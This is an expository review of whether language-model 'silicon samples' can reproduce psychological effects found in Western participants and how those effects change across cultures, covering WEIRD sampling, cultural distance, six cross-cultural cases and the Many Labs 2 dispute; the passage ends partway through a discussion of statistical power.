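# Do language model agents reproduce psychological effects found in Western samples, and do they fail where those effects fail in other cultures?

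## What WEIRD means, and how language models stand in for participants

Experimental psychology aims to describe how people in general think and behave, but most of its participants live in a few Western countries. Psychologists call these societies WEIRD, meaning Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. In the 2020s researchers also began to run psychology experiments on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large collections of text. Researchers give the model the text a participant would read and collect its answers in place of a participant's. They call a model used this way a simulated participant, an LLM agent or a silicon sample. They hope to use it to try out experiments cheaply, or to estimate the answers of people they cannot easily reach. Whether that works outside the West depends on how much human psychology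 varies between societies, and on how much of that variation the model has learned.

### The argument of 2010

The acronym comes from *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), a review of experiments that compared different populations. The review draws on the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's count of participants in studies published in leading journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Americans made up 68% of the participants, and Western industrialized countries together supplied 96%, though they hold 12% of the world's people. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates on psychology courses.

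A narrow sample does little harm if people everywhere respond alike, so Henrich and colleagues spend most of their review examining whether they do. One of their examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other. The illusion was too weak to detect among San foragers of the Kalahari. Henrich and colleagues also found large differences in fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and ideas of the self, and the Western participants were often at one end of the range.

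Henrich and colleagues concluded from this that WEIRD people are unusual among humans, and that American undergraduates may be one of the worst groups from which to generalize. Will Bennis and Douglas Medin disputed this in a commentary printed with the article, replying that psychologists develop and refine their tests on Western participants, which could by itself make those participants' results extreme. Henrich and colleagues accepted that this could happen, and left open whether WEIRD samples would still stand out once psychologists had studied more of the phenomena that matter elsewhere. Even if Americans are not extreme, there is a case for caution about language models as long as some effects differ between populations and nobody can tell which ones without testing them.

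Psychology's participants still came mostly from Western countries after the acronym became well known. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, cite a later count covering 2014 to 2018, in which 62% of samples were American, 14% came from other English-speaking countries and 17% from the rest of Europe. Many studies had moved online by then, often to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where most workers live in the United States or India.

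Henrich and his co-authors meant the word as a reminder to researchers, but it has often been used in other ways. *WEIRD* (Henrich, 2024), an encyclopedia entry, repeats three warnings from 2010 against dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, placing societies on a scale between the two, and reading a theory into the letters. Henrich compares the first mistake to discovering penguins and then grouping cobras, robins and ticks together as "non-penguins". *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024), which Henrich and both of his 2010 co-authors also co-wrote, objects to scoring countries on each letter of the acronym, as the replication project Many Labs 2 had done.

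### Levels, effects and cultural moderation

Two populations can differ in their average answer to a question, or in how much an experiment changes that answer. Suppose researchers ask people in two countries how willing they are to donate to a charity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of each sample first reads a message about how many others donate (the treatment), and half reads nothing (the control). A country's average answer in one condition is a level, and the difference between its averages in the two conditions is an effect.

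| Case | Country | Level, control | Level, treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels differ, effect the same | A | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| | B | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Control levels the same, effect differs | A | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| | B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

In the upper half of the table, people in B are more generous throughout, and the message works equally well in both countries. In the lower half, an ordinary survey would find no difference between the countries, but the message works only in A. This is called cultural moderation, which means that the size or direction of an effect differs between populations. Psychologists usually compare effects across studies with different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the answers, which gives the effect size *d*. If the standard deviation here is 2 points, an effect of +1.0 is *d* = 0.5.

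The distinction matters for models because a model can get one part right and the other wrong. In the lower half of the table, a model could match the control answers of both countries exactly but add a full point for the message in both, wrongly predicting an effect in B. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states this point in its title, where statistical realism means how closely simulated answers resemble human ones within a condition. A model could also place everyone in B two points too low and still estimate the effect correctly, because the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one condition from the other.

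### Cultural distance

Testing for cultural moderation requires a way to choose countries. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, offer a numerical measure of how differently two populations answer a survey of values. They used national samples from the 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 waves of the World Values Survey, which covers family, religion, politics and morals. These waves included 170,247 people in 80 countries. Because some societies favour extreme answers whatever the question, they merged "very important" with "rather important" and did the same with similar scales.

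The calculation comes from population genetics, where it measures how far two populations differ in their gene variants. For each survey question it compares two probabilities. Let *T* be the chance that two people drawn at random from both countries together give different answers, and *W* the chance that two people from the same country do. Then

distance = (*T* − *W*) / *T*

Suppose 70% of people answer yes in one country and 30% in another of equal size. Half of the combined population says yes, so two people drawn from it disagree with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, and *T* is 0.50. Two people from the same country disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, so *W* is 0.42. The distance on this question is (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.50, or 0.16. The overall distance between two countries is the average across questions.

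A distance of 0 means that two countries divide in the same way on every question. Canada is at 0.026 from the United States, Australia at 0.035, and Great Britain at 0.046. Japan is at 0.115, China at 0.150, and Egypt, the most distant country in Muthukrishna and colleagues' table, at 0.234. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues put the outer limit at approximately 0.3, which is still far from complete separation. On a yes-or-no question that splits the combined population evenly, 0.3 corresponds to about 77% yes in one country and 23% in the other, while Canada's value corresponds to 58% and 42%. The scale is not linear, so doubling the distance does not double the gap between the percentages.

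A country's distance from the United States also doesn't show in which direction it differs. Sweden (0.115) and Colombia (0.102) are about equally far from the United States, but they are 0.261 apart, which is more than the distance between the United States and Egypt. Countries also vary internally. Regions of the United States differ from one another by only 0.01 on average, while regions of India differ by 0.11, close to the distance between the United States and Japan. Still, the measure seems to capture something stable, since Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, reproduced earlier indices of distance from the United States and China with a different method. They trained classifiers to predict people's countries from their survey answers.

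What cultural distance summarizes, though, is levels. A large distance gives a reason to look for cultural moderation and does not show that any particular effect changes. For their computer simulations Schimmelpfennig and colleagues connected the two with a simple assumption:

effect in a country = American effect × (1 − *c* × distance / largest distance)

Here *c* stands for the influence of culture. At *c* = 0 the effect is the same everywhere, at 0.5 it is half as large in the most culturally distant country, and at 1 it disappears there. Real effects need not follow this linear pattern. Americans tend to credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures. In the meta-analysis that Henrich and colleagues cite, this self-serving bias was *d* = 1.05 in American samples and −0.30 in Japanese samples. Japan is only about half as culturally distant from the United States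 as Egypt is, yet the effect reverses there, which no value of *c* between 0 and 1 can produce.

### How a simulated participant is made

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. What it learns about human behaviour therefore depends on who wrote that text and about whom. English accounts for a much larger share of the web than of the world's speakers, and internet access was very uneven when people wrote the older parts of the web. Henrich and colleagues reported in 2010 that 74% of North Americans were online, compared with 26% of the world. Psychology articles and textbooks add to the Western skew because they often report results from American students as facts about "people", and a model that has learned from them may repeat the American result for anyone it simulates. The training text may also contain an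 experiment or its published result, which researchers call contamination. The model may then recall the answer instead of simulating a participant.

Developers then train the model further to make answers that people prefer more likely. Typically, human raters compare candidate answers, or the developer writes guidelines for good answers. If the raters and guidelines mostly reflect Western ideas of a polite, fair or reasonable reply, the model's answers shift toward those ideas. This stage may also narrow the range of answers, because a good assistant gives one sound reply to a question about divorce or obedience, while a population gives many, including some that a rater would mark down.

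The researcher supplies a prompt containing the experiment's instructions, the story or message for one condition, and the answer scale. These materials can introduce skew, because American researchers wrote many of the classic ones in English for American students. Even a faithfully translated scenario can describe a situation that means something different to readers in another culture.

Some studies add a country persona, a few lines telling the model to answer as, say, a 40-year-old woman from Egypt with a secondary education. If most of what the model has learned about Egypt comes from foreigners writing in English, its answers may reflect an outsider's idea of an Egyptian. The persona may also shift the model's average answers while leaving the effect the same size as in American samples. For a country like India, a persona that names only the country leaves out regional differences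 that are as large as many differences between countries.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers repeat the prompt, often hundreds of times per condition, and treat the answers as a sample. More repetitions give a more precise estimate of the model's answers to that prompt, but they add no information about Egyptians and don't reduce a bias toward Western answers.

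The last step is to apply the human study's statistical test to the simulated answers. Here the Western skew comes from the choice of human results for comparison. Henrich observes that when a model is claimed to perform like humans, the humans are nearly always WEIRD. Henrich also mentions evidence that ChatGPT's answers resemble those of Americans more than those of people in Africa or the Middle East. We can't tell from this resemblance alone which stage produced it, because one-sided text and one-sided raters could affect the answers in the same way.

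*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) builds its simulated participants from real respondents in two climate experiments, rather than from a few demographic facts as some studies do. One experiment told Americans that 79% of their fellow Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming, and the other gave people in 11 countries the corresponding figure for their own country. Each respondent's answers from before the treatment became a persona, which then answered under both conditions in separate sessions, something no human participant can do. Fixing the persona keeps the model from answering as one kind of person in the control condition and another in the treatment condition, which would look like an effect of the message. A single regression on the human and simulated data then estimates the gap between their average treatment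 effects, meaning the average difference the message makes compared with the control group.

We can ask whether a model reproduces the effects found in Western samples, and whether it reproduces how those effects change elsewhere. A comparison with one Western experiment can answer the first question. The second requires running the same experiment on people in at least two countries and simulating each, because a model that produced the American effect for every country would pass any test that used only Americans.

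## Effects that change outside Western samples

A simulation that gave the American result for every country would be wrong only where people elsewhere respond differently. Researchers have reported such differences in vision, bargaining, cooperation, moral judgment, conformity and motivation. In one of six well-known cases, the level of a response changes, and in the other five an effect shrinks, disappears or grows. The evidence is much better for some cases than for others, and the most famous, a visual illusion, is now the most disputed.

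### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Most Western adults see a line with fins that spread outward at its ends as longer than an equal line with ordinary arrowheads. Researchers measure this illusion, the effect of the fins on apparent length, by how much longer the arrowhead line must be before people judge the two lines equal.

*The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, 1968), a reprinted summary of the authors' 1966 book, describes a six-year project that tested 1,878 people in 14 non-European locations and the United States. Participants said which line in each of a series of drawings was longer. The team printed the lines and fins in different colours and left a gap between them so that interpreters could ask about the lines without confusion. Fieldworkers also gave each person a short comprehension test.

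McCauley and Henrich (2006) report in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* that the strength of the illusion was 19% for adults in Evanston, Illinois, 1% for San adults and zero for Suku children in the Congo. Children mostly saw a stronger illusion than adults from their own society, but societies with more susceptible adults also tended to have more susceptible children (correlation 0.81). McCauley and Henrich infer that whatever causes the difference between societies has much of its effect before the age of 11.

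Segall and his co-authors proposed that people who grow up among rectangular rooms and buildings learn to see certain angles as corners. A line with spreading fins resembles the far corner of a room, so the visual system treats it as more distant and therefore longer. Experience with pictures drawn in perspective might have a similar effect.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. They cite an experiment in which guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal, the fish preferred the one with spreading fins, although they had grown up in a tank with only gravel and plants. Another team used a laser to scan natural landscapes without buildings and found that shapes like the spreading fins tend to come from longer objects. The tendency was no stronger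 in scenes with buildings. People also experience the illusion when curves or dots replace the fins, and when they feel raised lines while blindfolded. Researchers also tested nine children in north India who had been blind from birth with cataracts, shortly after removing the eyepatches they wore following surgery. All nine chose the line with spreading fins on every version of the drawing.

These findings count heavily against the idea that people need a particular visual environment to see the illusion. They don't settle whether its strength varies between populations, because experience could still strengthen or weaken a tendency that everyone is born with. Amir and Firestone therefore also go back to the original data, where they find several problems:

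- Some fieldworkers could not be sure what their interpreters had told participants, and one admitted to an impulse to correct answers that did not fit expectations.
- The team excluded people whose answers looked careless. This included anyone who chose the line with spreading fins every time, which a highly susceptible person might well do. Some samples lost more than half their members. Amir and Firestone list 100 Zulu participants, while McCauley and Henrich's figures cover only 35. With everyone included, the Zulu score moves closer to the Western ones.
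- Other studies found the opposite pattern. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported a stronger illusion among the forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga of India than among the English, and a later study in South Africa found it stronger among rural Xhosa than urban Xhosa.

The evidence fits the carpentry explanation least well. Only the Zulu and San participants lived mainly in round houses. The Bété of the Ivory Coast had rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows, yet they were among the least susceptible groups, as were labourers at a South African gold mine.

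Two findings still suggest that some of the variation is real. Segall and colleagues repeated their analysis with all 1,878 people and reported substantially the same results. They also tested the horizontal-vertical illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than a flat one of the same length, and many non-Western samples were more susceptible to it than Europeans and Americans were. Misunderstood instructions might weaken every illusion, but it is harder to see how they could weaken one and strengthen another.

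More recent studies have also given mixed results. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes a comparison of Himba people in rural Namibia with city dwellers in Britain and the United States. In an image containing both circles and rectangles, the Himba tended to pick out the circles first, while the city dwellers tended to pick out the rectangles. But a study of Americans and Chinese found no strong difference in an illusion about the size of circles. The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion probably varies somewhat across cultures, but the contrast between 19% and 1% is too uncertain to use as a test. An evaluator could not safely mark a model wrong for reporting the illusion while simulating a San participant.

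### Offers in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment in which two anonymous players play once for real money. One player, the proposer, is given a sum such as $10 and offers part of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts an offer of $3, the proposer keeps $7. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

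When university students in the United States, Europe and Asia play the ultimatum game, the average offer is usually between 40% and 50% of the money, and responders often reject offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s, some researchers were treating this as evidence that all humans share an evolved sense of fairness.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Behaviour varied far more than it had among students. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever rejected a low offer. However, *In Search of Homo Economicus*, an earlier report on the project, notes that no society behaved as the theory of pure self-interest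 predicts.

A second round of experiments added American adults and the dictator game, in which the responder cannot reject the offer. The Americans made the highest average offer of 15 societies in the dictator game, nearly double that of the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. In the ultimatum game, only the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea offered more than the Americans.

Much of the famous contrast between societies in the ultimatum game is in the average offer, which measures how generous people are in one situation, not how they respond to a change in conditions. Rejections also show how responders react as offers get larger, and the direction of that reaction differs between societies. Students do not reject offers for being too generous. Henrich and colleagues report in their 2010 review that in almost half of the small-scale societies, responders became more likely to reject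 an offer as it rose above 50% of the money. Other researchers have since seen this in Russia and China, and to a lesser degree among non-student adults in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands. One possible reason is that a large gift can leave the receiver with an obligation, as it does in parts of New Guinea. Attempts to explain these rejections as confusion have found no support.

Students also differ from other adults in the same country. In the dictator game, first-year American students gave 32% on average and adults in Missouri gave 47%. When even the experimenter cannot know who gave what, students' offers change much more than those of other adults, and in some adult populations outside the United States offers do not change at all. So comparing American students with foragers mixes the difference between countries with the difference between students and other adults.

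The proposed explanation for the offers combines market integration, meaning how much people rely on buying, selling and wage work, with how much a family's living depends on cooperating with people outside it. Hunting whales from a boat, for example, requires a great deal of such cooperation. Societies that were higher on these two measures made more generous offers, and the measures accounted for a substantial part of the differences between groups. Individual traits such as wealth or age did not consistently predict how people played. In the second round, market integration was again associated with higher offers, and so was belonging to a world religion. People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers.

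The link with markets appeared twice, which is encouraging, but it is still a correlation across a small number of societies. Causation could run in both directions, because people who deal fairly with strangers may find it easier to build markets. Players in different societies may also have understood the game differently. Even under the same rules, accepting money from an anonymous person may resemble receiving a gift in one place and making a sale in another. The differences would then still be real, but they would reflect what people think the game is about, and not necessarily how much they value fairness.

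### Punishment in public goods games

A public goods game tests whether people will pay for something that benefits their whole group. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared students in 16 cities, from Boston and Copenhagen to Athens, Riyadh and Chengdu. Using students everywhere kept age and education fairly similar. There were 1,120 participants in all, who played in groups of four, and each player started every round with 20 tokens. Players chose how many to keep and how many to put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it:

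earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions

Each player ends up with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token they contribute, so each earns more by keeping everything, whatever the others do.

The groups played ten rounds like this and ten with a second stage, in which players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. In earlier experiments, mostly with Western students, people punished free riders (players who contribute little but share the proceeds), and contributions rose.

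A single round shows why this works and how it can fail. Suppose players A and B contribute all 20 tokens, C contributes nothing, and D, who never punishes anyone, is deciding what to do.

| What the others do | D earns by contributing 20 | D earns by contributing 0 | Better for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 24 | 36 | Keep, by 12 |
| A and B each spend 3 tokens on every free rider | 24 | 18 | Contribute, by 6 |
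| C also spends 3 tokens on every contributor | 15 | 18 | Keep, by 3 |

In the second row, A and B each punish D by 9 tokens if D keeps everything, so D does better by contributing. In the third row, C, who contributed nothing, punishes D by 9 tokens for contributing, so D again does better by free riding. This punishment also makes the group poorer, because each token spent on it removes four from the total, one from the punisher and three from the target.

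Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. It was rare in Boston and common in cities such as Athens and Muscat. Adding punishment raised the average contribution in Boston from about 9 tokens to 18, while the average in Athens stayed at about 6. The effect of adding punishment is therefore weaker in some cities and absent in others. Henrich and colleagues cite antisocial punishment as an example of behaviour found in some populations and not in others.

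However, contributions also rose strongly in Seoul and Chengdu, so the effect did not separate Western from non-Western cities. A model that had learned only to contrast Western cooperation with non-Western distrust would mispredict the results in these two cities.

The proposed explanation is that norms and institutions differ between countries. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. People who do not trust strangers or officials to enforce rules fairly may see punishment from a stranger as an attack and retaliate. Some antisocial punishment looks like revenge for punishment in an earlier round. But the comparison covers only 16 groups of students, who were not randomly assigned to institutions, so it cannot separate the effect of the rule of law from other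 differences between their countries. The evidence that punishment raises cooperation in some places and not in others is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

### Intention in moral judgment

Law and everyday morality in the West treat deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) tested whether others do the same by questioning 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza, the Himba and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine.

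Participants heard short stories about theft, physical harm, poisoning and a broken food taboo, and judged how bad each act was. Some heard that the person acted on purpose, and others heard that it was an accident. The effect of intention is the difference between the judgments in these two cases, which is separate from how severely people judge harm in general.

The effect of intention was largest in the two Western samples and much smaller in several others, with Yasawa at the low end. Henrich writes that some societies place "little or no emphasis" on mental states. Barrett and colleagues conclude, a little more cautiously, that people in every society took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but differed in how much and for which offences. It is therefore better to say that the effect shrinks, in places almost to nothing, than that whole societies ignore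 intention. A rating scale can also hide the effect, because people who give the worst possible rating to someone who poisons a water supply by accident cannot rate deliberate poisoning as worse.

Kinship may help explain the variation. In many societies, relatives share responsibility for harm and for repairing it. If one clan has injured another, compensation can matter more than the culprit's intentions. Curtin and colleagues (2020), in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment across societies*, extended the data from the same ten societies and found that people relied less on intentions where kinship-based institutions were stronger. They also searched anthropological records and found many societies that held people liable for accidents. The records are consistent with the experiments, but the experiments cover only ten populations. Local norms about discussing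 other people's minds could also matter. In some Pacific societies, including Fiji, people consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking, so a participant might notice an intention and still choose not to give it weight.

### Conformity to a unanimous majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. In the experiment, each participant first heard several people who were working for Asch give the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time.

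*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combines 133 studies that used Asch's task or close variants of it in 17 countries. Conformity was higher in countries that surveys classify as collectivist, where people give more weight to group belonging and harmony, than in individualist countries, where they give more weight to independence. So the effect is larger outside the societies where psychologists first measured it. Studies usually report how often participants followed the majority, without subtracting the errors people make alone. Because people make almost no errors alone, this rate is close to the size of the effect.

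Bond and Smith took their scores for individualism and collectivism from three separate surveys, and conformity was related to the scores from all three, which is better support than a single survey could give. However, the conformity studies were run separately by laboratories in different countries and decades, with different kinds of participants and majorities of different sizes. Bond and Smith adjusted statistically for these differences, which is less reliable than running the same procedure everywhere.

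They also found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, so there isn't a single American effect to compare with the rest of the world. Henrich and colleagues cite research in which conformity also varied with social class. Americans without a college education were more inclined to conform than graduates, and behaved more like East Asian participants. A simulated participant based on Asch's own results could therefore be wrong for American students today as well as for people in other countries.

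### Money and other incentives

*The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures* (Medvedev and colleagues, 2024) compares how hard people work for money with how hard they work for other reasons, such as a chance to compete or to help somebody. The researchers measured how much effort 8,133 people in six countries put into simple tasks under each kind of incentive. The advantage of money was larger in the United States and Britain than in China, India, Mexico and South Africa.

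The difference in effort between people who are paid and people who are asked to help others is smaller in India than in the United States. A manager who replaced payment with an appeal to help others would therefore lose less effort in India. This does not mean that people in India do not care about money or that they work less overall. Income alone might suggest the opposite pattern, since the same payment buys more in a poorer country.

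Medvedev and colleagues suggest that people in WEIRD societies are more used to treating work as an exchange of time and effort for material reward. In their last study, they tested a version of this idea by randomly assigning 2,065 bilingual Facebook users in India to do the task in Hindi or English. People who received money put in 27% more effort than those who received a psychological incentive when the task was in Hindi, and 52% more when it was in English.

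Unlike the comparisons between countries, this study used random assignment, so the people who worked in English were not richer or more Westernized on average than those who worked in Hindi. Something about the language must therefore have changed the effect, but it is less clear what. English could bring to mind a way of thinking common in market societies, but in India it is also the language of many offices and schools, where people may expect payment or marks for what they do. The experiment supports a cultural explanation but does not show that exposure to markets is the cause.

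### Whether the cases are typical

All six cases became well known partly because they show differences. Similar responses in two countries make a less surprising result to publish, and a reviewer who wants to warn against narrow samples has a reason to choose the sharpest contrasts. By the time their review appeared in 2010, Henrich and colleagues had already faced the criticism that they selected for differences. They reply that they looked for phenomena that researchers had assumed were universal and had tested in diverse populations, and that they also listed similarities. They add that the same methods have found differences in some areas and similarities in others, so one cannot accept the similarities and dismiss the differences as errors of method.

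This is a reasonable defence of the individual findings, but it does not show how common such findings are. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that most phenomena lack the comparative data needed to judge how unusual WEIRD people are. To estimate how often effects change, researchers would have to choose a set of effects without knowing which ones vary and test them all in many countries, as some large replication projects have tried to do. The six cases show only that researchers running simulations cannot assume that a Western effect is the same size everywhere, or that it is always weaker elsewhere.

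| Case | What differs | Change outside the usual Western samples | Proposed explanation and its support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | Effect | Reported to shrink, and to disappear among the San; the data are disputed | Carpentered surroundings; weak |
| Ultimatum game offers | Level | Often lower, in a few societies higher | Markets and gains from cooperation; correlation found in two rounds of research |
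| Punishment in public goods games | Effect | Shrinks or disappears in some cities, remains strong in others | Civic norms and rule of law; correlation across 16 student samples |
| Intention in moral judgment | Effect | Shrinks, in places almost to zero | Kinship and local norms; correlation across ten societies, with support from anthropological records |
| Conformity in Asch's task | Effect | Grows in collectivist countries | Collectivism; correlation with three surveys, but from studies that differ in method |
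| Money against psychological incentives | Effect | Shrinks | Habits of market exchange; an experiment supports a role for culture, but not markets in particular |

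## Effects that hold across countries, and the dispute over Many Labs 2

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories to test how much psychological effects vary between samples and settings. They found few differences between Western and other samples. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2024) argued in reply that the project was unlikely to detect such differences even if they were large. Three other projects have each tested one group of related effects in 19 to 61 countries.

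### Twenty-eight effects in 125 samples

Klein and colleagues asked psychologists to nominate effects and received more than 100 nominations. They preferred short, much-cited studies that could run in a web browser, and chose a mix of effects that psychologists expected to depend on the sample and effects that seemed stable. They do not claim that the final list represents psychology as a whole. Before collecting data, they asked the original researchers for advice, had the procedures peer reviewed and publicly registered their analysis plan.

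Each participant completed one of two half-hour sets, which covered 13 and 15 effects in random order. Local teams translated the materials, checked them by translating them back into English, and converted prices into local currency. Of the 125 samples, 39 came from the United States, 16 from East, South and Southeast Asia, and six from Africa. The average participant was 22 or 23 years old.

Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated in the original direction with statistical significance (*p* < 0.05). The others were close to zero or went slightly the other way, and the median effect size fell from *d* = 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Culture cannot weaken an effect that is absent everywhere, so only about half of the effects could provide much evidence about cultural moderation.

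Several of the effects that did replicate appeared almost everywhere:

| Effect | Result across all samples | *d* | Samples with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence bias | People knew that a student had been told which side of the death-penalty debate to argue, but still took the essay as a sign of the student's real opinion | 1.82 | 100% |
| Trolley dilemma | 71% accepted diverting a train so that it killed one person instead of five; 17% accepted pushing a man in front of it to save five | 1.35 | 100% |
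| False consensus | People who chose one option in a supermarket scenario thought 69% of others would choose it too; people who chose the other option thought 43% would | 1.18 | 100% |
| Less-is-better | A friend who gave an expensive scarf seemed more generous than one who gave a cheap coat, although the coat cost more | 0.78 | 89% |

Klein and colleagues also found that the effect being tested accounted for about 78% of the variation in results, while the sample accounted for 0.4%. The sample figure measures only whether some samples show larger effects overall, so it doesn't rule out cultural differences in individual effects. If people in Hong Kong responded more strongly than Americans in one experiment and less strongly in another, the two differences would largely cancel out. To detect cultural moderation, researchers have to compare populations one effect at a time.

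### The three effects that differed

For that comparison, Klein and colleagues scored each country on the traits in the WEIRD acronym and split the samples at the average score, which put 86 in a WEIRD group and 39 in a "less WEIRD" group. At the usual significance threshold, 28 tests would produce one or two false positives on average, so they used a stricter threshold, which three effects passed.

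One effect came from a study in which people marked on the map of an imaginary city where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans placed the rich person further north (*d* = 1.03), and people in Hong Kong, where wealth is concentrated in the south, placed the rich person further south (*d* = −0.55). Participants anywhere who said that richer people lived in the north of their own hometown gave similar answers to the Americans (*d* = 0.99). So people in both places seem to assume that an unfamiliar city resembles their own, and the effect reverses because the cities differ.

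The second was the side-effect effect, first reported by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. When someone goes ahead with a plan knowing that it will have a side effect, and does not care whether it happens, people are much more likely to call the side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. The difference was very large overall (*d* = 1.75) and significant in 95% of samples, but it was smaller in the less WEIRD group. *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures* (Robbins, Shepard and Rochat, 2017) also reports that such judgments vary. This fits the finding from ten societies that people differ in how much weight they give to intentions, although the tasks were different.

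In the remaining study, people sorted an object into one of two groups. One group shared a single feature with the object, and the other resembled it more generally. People relied on the single feature more often when asked which group the object "belongs to" than when asked which group it is "similar to". The effect of the wording was *d* = 0.95 in the WEIRD samples and 0.56 in the others. Klein and colleagues describe 13 of the 14 most reliable effects as similar in size in both sets of samples, which overstates the similarity in this case.

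The sorting study was one of four on the list whose original authors had compared cultures. The results of those four are a useful check on the literature about cultural differences:

| Effect | Original Western sample | Original comparison sample | WEIRD samples in Many Labs 2 | Less WEIRD samples in Many Labs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence bias | 2.47 (United States) | 0.74 (Japan) | 1.81 | 1.84 |
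| Wording of the sorting question | 0.00 (European Americans) | 0.67 (East Asians) | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Rich people live in the north | 0.83 (United States) | −0.59 (Hong Kong) | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Seeing personal rather than interpersonal actions as choices | 0.04 (United States) | −0.65 (India) | −0.21 | −0.12 |

Only the map study roughly replicated the original result. In the sorting study, the difference between the groups was reversed. This is less damaging than it looks, because the original authors had predicted a difference in how often each group relies on a single feature and had made no prediction about the effect of the wording.

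The less WEIRD group also does not represent any one country well. It combined samples from several continents, so the figure of 1.84 for correspondence bias does not show that Japanese participants respond like Americans. In a direct test in Indian university laboratories, 122 participants called 63% of their actions choices whether the actions were personal or interpersonal, so the difference reported in the original study did not appear. The correspondence-bias study had compared 58 Americans with 49 Japanese, and a difference between groups that small can easily arise by chance. Some published cultural differences probably arose this way, and a language model that fails to reproduce one of them may be accurate.

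### What the critics object to

One of the critics, Ara Norenzayan, also led the original sorting study. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues praise the project and accept that its authors labelled the cultural comparison exploratory. But the result appears in the abstract, and about 50 of the 403 later articles they examined cite the project on culture.

Their most serious objection is that the participants were too culturally similar. Americans made up 39% of them, and the teams recruited through universities and online marketplaces, which tend to reach educated people who are comfortable with computers. A student in Lagos or Delhi may be culturally closer to an American student than most Nigerians or Indians are. Even judged by country alone, 91% of the samples came from places within a cultural distance of 0.15 from the United States, while distances in the World Values Survey reach about 0.3.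 The average sample was at 0.055, closer to the United States than Germany is (0.069).

They also object to the split into two groups. It grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden rather than with Uruguay and Costa Rica, and South Africa with China and India. It also assigned every participant the culture of the country where the laboratory was, although 16% were born elsewhere. Migrants made up 61% of the sample from the United Arab Emirates and 45% of the sample from Canada. Mixing dissimilar people within each group makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect.

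Another complaint is that Klein and colleagues chose the effects without a theory of which ones should vary. This is a fair criticism of the map study, since there is no reason for rich people to live in the north of cities around the world, and we learn little by averaging over dozens of countries. The complaint is weaker as a general objection, because we could not learn how often effects vary from a list limited to those that theory expects to vary.

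### Whether the project could have found a difference

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Many Labs 2 had very high power to tell whether an effect existed at all, because thousands of people took part in each experiment. Comparing countries is much harder. A typical sample had about 120 people, and when half of them are in each condition, the standard error of *d* is roughly

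2 / √120 ≈ 0.18

Suppose an effect is 0.35 in the United States and half that size in the most culturally distant country. The difference would be about 0.18, which is no larger than the standard error of a single sample. The difference would be smaller for countries culturally closer to the United States. Combining samples reduces the standard error, but few of the samples came from culturally distant countries.

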